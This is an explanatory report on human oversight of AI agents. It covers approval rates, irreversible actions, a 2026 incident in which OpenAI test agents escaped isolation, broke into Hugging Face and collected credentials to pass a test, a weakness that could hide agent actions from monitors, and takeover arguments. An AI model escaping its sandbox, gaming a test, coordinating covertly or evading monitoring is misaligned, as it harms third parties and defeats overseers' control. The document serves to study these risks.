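People are less involved in an agent's work when the task is complex. On Anthropic's service for software developers, people had some involvement in 87% of the actions in the simplest tasks and 67% in highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers, hypothesizes that people also review each request less closely as the number in a session grows. Nobody has tested this on these developers yet, but the reviewer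 queues described earlier give a reason to expect it.

### The actions nobody can take back

Most of what agents do can be undone. In a sample of 998,481 actions, Anthropic found that 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions, and the percentages don't show how many of those a person had approved.

If people could identify irreversible actions in advance, they could review those carefully and let the rest go ahead. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 8 of them (0.8%) irreversible, and a proper review takes two minutes per action. Reviewing every action would take about 33 hours, while reviewing only the irreversible ones would take 16 minutes. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends a similar arrangement, in which low-risk actions proceed, risky ones need approval and some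 are never allowed.

The actions are difficult to classify. Anthropic had its own model, Claude, classify each one without the steps around it, and the danger can lie in something neither the agent nor its user knows about. PocketOS's agent used an access key that the company had obtained for managing web addresses, but the key also allowed its holder to delete the live database. Another agent, exploring a gym's booking system, removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore their place. The stranger had no dealings with the agent or its user, so they had no chance to object.

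Restricting access in advance, as Replit did by separating its databases, also protects against actions that someone would have misjudged. It makes the agent somewhat less useful, since an agent that can't reach the live database can't repair it.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It ran the tests in an isolated environment and switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. Agents got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for material that would help them pass. The date comes from OpenAI's technical report and its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

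| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on a shared internal service |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using this message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a test and advise that they need not stop the run |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have gained control of the shared service, and take it offline |
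| 7 July | Tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and starts to contain them |

OpenAI had about three days to prevent the break-in after the agents reached the internet on 8 July, but it took eleven days to notice. Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack first and ended it two days later, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible.

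*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI realised that it and Hugging Face were investigating the same incident. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some passwords and keys that OpenAI's investigators had found in the agents' possession, and Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them. As with the Post Office's branches, the two sets of records had to be compared because neither was enough on its own.

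An OpenAI team saw warning signs in May but did not get them to the people who led the response in July, who therefore didn't understand what the message board meant. In June, staff saw suspicious activity, understood where it came from and judged that it could continue. In July, OpenAI stopped the tests but restarted them two days later, after repairing the faults it had found. The agents found another way out within about a day. The pause was safe, because a test can wait for weeks without harming anyone, but OpenAI ended it too early. The company accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

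The companies could reverse part of the harm by cancelling the stolen passwords and rebuilding the systems. But the agents had downloaded four private collections of Hugging Face's code, and some had copied private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

### A new deadline of 30 minutes

OpenAI now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring raises a concern, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If the alert indicates a serious security breach, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't.

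The second rule may matter more than the speed. In June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule, doubt is a reason to stop. This fits the earlier calculation that when stopping does little harm, it is worthwhile even if most stops prove unnecessary.

An hour's delay would have been short enough to keep the agents out of Hugging Face, but it is too long to stop an agent that deletes a database in nine seconds. The hour also starts only when the monitoring raises a concern. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked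 the repairs.

### The argument that there is no second attempt

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could spend weeks studying what had gone wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people won't get that chance with a sufficiently capable system. He holds that developers must succeed on the first critical try because a failure at that level of capability would kill everyone. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the idea in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024). The argument can be set out in five premises.

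1. Somebody will run an AI system that could take control away from humanity if it tried.
2. The system may have goals that give it a reason to try.
3. If it tries, people won't be able to stop it in time.
4. Once it has succeeded, nobody can undo the result.
5. Nothing that happened earlier will have shown developers reliably how the system behaves in that position.

If all five are true, human intervention cannot deal with this error, and safety depends on getting the system right beforehand. The argument doesn't imply that disaster is certain, because a developer might succeed at the first attempt, as engineers sometimes do.

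The third and fourth premises add less than they seem to, because a system that "could take control" is already one that people could not stop, and the kind of takeover in question is already one that people could not reverse. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the other three premises.

People can try to make the first premise false by never giving any single system that much power, an option Carlsmith discusses. If power stays spread among many systems, several of them would have to act together, and it becomes harder to say which moment is the first critical try. The Hugging Face incident makes this less reassuring, because agents working on separate tasks began to cooperate without being asked. But they also got in each other's way, and their joint project was very far from controlling a country.

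Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that severe harm is not the same as extinction. People live in scattered places and can adapt, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail. Evidence for one step, such as an agent escaping from a test, doesn't establish the next. It is fair to ask for this explanation, but permanent loss of control would be a catastrophe even if everyone survived.

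For the second premise, Sienicki and Sienicki cite earlier work by Carlsmith, which argues that a system may seek resources or influence because they help with almost any goal, even if it has no hostility to people. They stress that this depends on the system and its constraints, and that not every capable AI must behave this way. OpenAI's agents collected passwords and access rights to pass a test, which is small-scale evidence for this mechanism but not evidence of a wish to take over anything.

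### Do smaller failures teach enough?

The main reply to the fifth premise is that smaller, visible failures will come first and developers will learn from them. Aviation became safer this way. OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a warning shot.

How much the warnings help depends on how many dangerous faults show themselves early. Let *p* be the chance that the first system able to take control would do so if developers learned nothing. Let *h* be the share of this risk that comes from faults that stay hidden until that point. Suppose that each smaller failure lets developers remove a share *f* of the remaining visible risk. After *n* such lessons, the chance is

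*p* × (*h* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*)^*n*).

With invented values of 20% for *p*, a quarter for *h* and a half for *f*, four lessons reduce the chance from 20% to about 6%. Further lessons can't bring it below 5%, because they don't fix the hidden faults. Someone who thinks *h* is nearly zero will expect experience to solve most of the problem. Yudkowsky in effect argues that *h* is large.

There are reasons to think it is not zero. If a system behaves well only because it could not yet succeed at anything else, developers see no failure to learn from. Such a system would need some awareness of its situation, and current agents have a little. OpenAI reports that the agents in July reasoned, incorrectly, about how the test would be scored, and kept attacking Hugging Face partly because they thought the answer they had already found would not be enough.

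The same incident is also evidence against a very large *h*. The agents wrote out much of their reasoning, including doubts about whether they had permission, and investigators could read it afterwards. Smaller incidents over the two months before the attack had shown signs of the same problem, and developers could have prevented the larger failure by following them up.

The record on *f* is mixed. After July, OpenAI tightened its isolation and monitoring, yet in September one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI also reported that an outside testing company, Irregular, had mistakenly given models internet access in tests meant to be isolated. People had learned that models would use such gaps, but had not learned how to avoid leaving them. But OpenAI contained the September incident and stopped training to work on its defences, a much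 stronger response than the one in June.

People learn from a failure only if they notice it, understand it and change something before the next one. Small failures make this possible but don't guarantee it. The reply to Yudkowsky is strongest where someone outside the company can check that the change was made.

### Losing control slowly

People could also lose control gradually, without any AI system deceiving anyone or attacking anything. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people's interests partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions may depend less on people and respond less to what they want.

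This argument is almost the reverse of the one about a single attempt. People may have decades to act, so time is the last condition to fail. Visibility fails first, because nothing plainly goes wrong at any one moment. Each decision to hand a task to AI may save money and improve the service, and a citizen who gets her tax refund in a day instead of a month has no reason to report an error.

Going back then becomes harder, as it did for the hospital that gradually handed its clerical work to software. It is easy to misjudge how long a return will remain possible. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tax office needs 100 trained people to run without AI. It has 100 when the AI takes over, and 10 leave each year without replacement. If the office had to return to human work, each trained person could teach two others a year. For the first six years, it could get back to 100 people within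 a year. After nine years, with 10 people left, it would need three years. After ten, no trained people would be left to teach others. An official who checked in the sixth year would correctly conclude that the office could still go back easily, but it would be able to do so for only four more years.

Like the hospital, the office could pay to keep some staff practised in the work. It could also hire people from elsewhere, unless every other office has made the same change. Competition makes both remedies harder. A company that keeps spare staff has higher costs than its rivals, and a government that slows automation may fear falling behind its neighbours. Companies and governments might all prefer to keep the ability to reverse the change, but be unable to afford it alone.

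Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people can delegate a great deal of work without being disempowered if they keep the right to decide, other suppliers to turn to, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The danger begins when these no longer offer a realistic way to reverse the delegation. Voters have reversed long-standing policies before, and countries that automate at different speeds can learn from one another.

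Those are good reasons to doubt that the process must end in permanent loss of control, but they hold only while people can still take the work back from the AI. A government could test this by switching off the AI in one office for a week each year. If the staff can't cope, the government will have found the problem while people elsewhere can still teach them.

### Two pauses at OpenAI

Developers can still stop training their systems, as OpenAI showed twice in 2026. In August, it said it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. In September, after the research model reached the internet, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times.

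OpenAI said the stops came at great cost and delayed its research. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports expert estimates that the computing power used to investigate the Hugging Face attack alone cost between $4 million and $15 million. During the autumn pause, OpenAI checked its defences by having teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before training resumed.

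The pauses are good evidence for the fourth of the five premises for human intervention, that a decision to stop takes effect. Training is easy to stop safely because an AI system that isn't running does nothing. The pauses also show that a company will sometimes stop even when doing so sets it back.

The two pauses provide much less evidence for the other premises. Both followed incidents, so they don't show that OpenAI would notice a dangerous system before an incident occurred. Both were also partial. In August, smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. The systems OpenAI stopped were inside its own data centres. Stopping a model that thousands of businesses rely on would itself cause harm, and its developer may be unable to stop copies that others hold.

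A short pause also sacrifices little compared with one that might let a rival take the lead. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that a race between the United States and China could lead both to cut back on safety. They don't think China is racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and recommend that the United States avoid provoking China. If they are right, willingness to pause depends partly on what each side believes about the other, and the two-week pause in August can't show how long that willingness would last under more pressure.

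### When AI speeds up AI research

Automated research could shorten the time between warnings. AI systems already write much of the software that developers use to build new ones. If better systems speed up the work on their successors, each generation could arrive sooner than the last. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the early stages of this may already be visible. They also cite sceptics who point out that new ideas still take time to pass through procurement and production. That objection is stronger for factories and power stations than for research done mostly on computers, though such research still needs chips.

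Faster progress gives developers fewer chances to learn from failures. Suppose (again with invented figures) that they need three months to understand a failure and remove its causes. If a year passes between the first serious warnings and a system that could take control, they can do this four times, and with the values used earlier, the remaining chance of disaster is about 6%. If automated research shortens that year to three months, they can do it only once, and the chance is 12.5%, even if they are just as careful and the warnings are just as clear.

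AI might speed up the repairs too. If developers could understand and fix a failure in three weeks instead of three months, they would again have time for four lessons. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Sienicki and Sienicki treat the problem as a comparison between how fast AI's capabilities grow and how fast people's capacity to control them grows. They warn that neither has an agreed measure, and that a widening gap doesn't prove that control has become inadequate, since people may still have more capacity than they need.

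Some parts of oversight can speed up more than others. Software can read through a million agent actions overnight, but a fault that appears only in use will take as long to appear as before. Faster checking doesn't remove blind spots that the maker and checker share, and people don't think any faster than they used to. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff have 30 minutes to decide whether an alert is false. If agents become ten times as fast, they will do in those 30 minutes what now takes them five hours.
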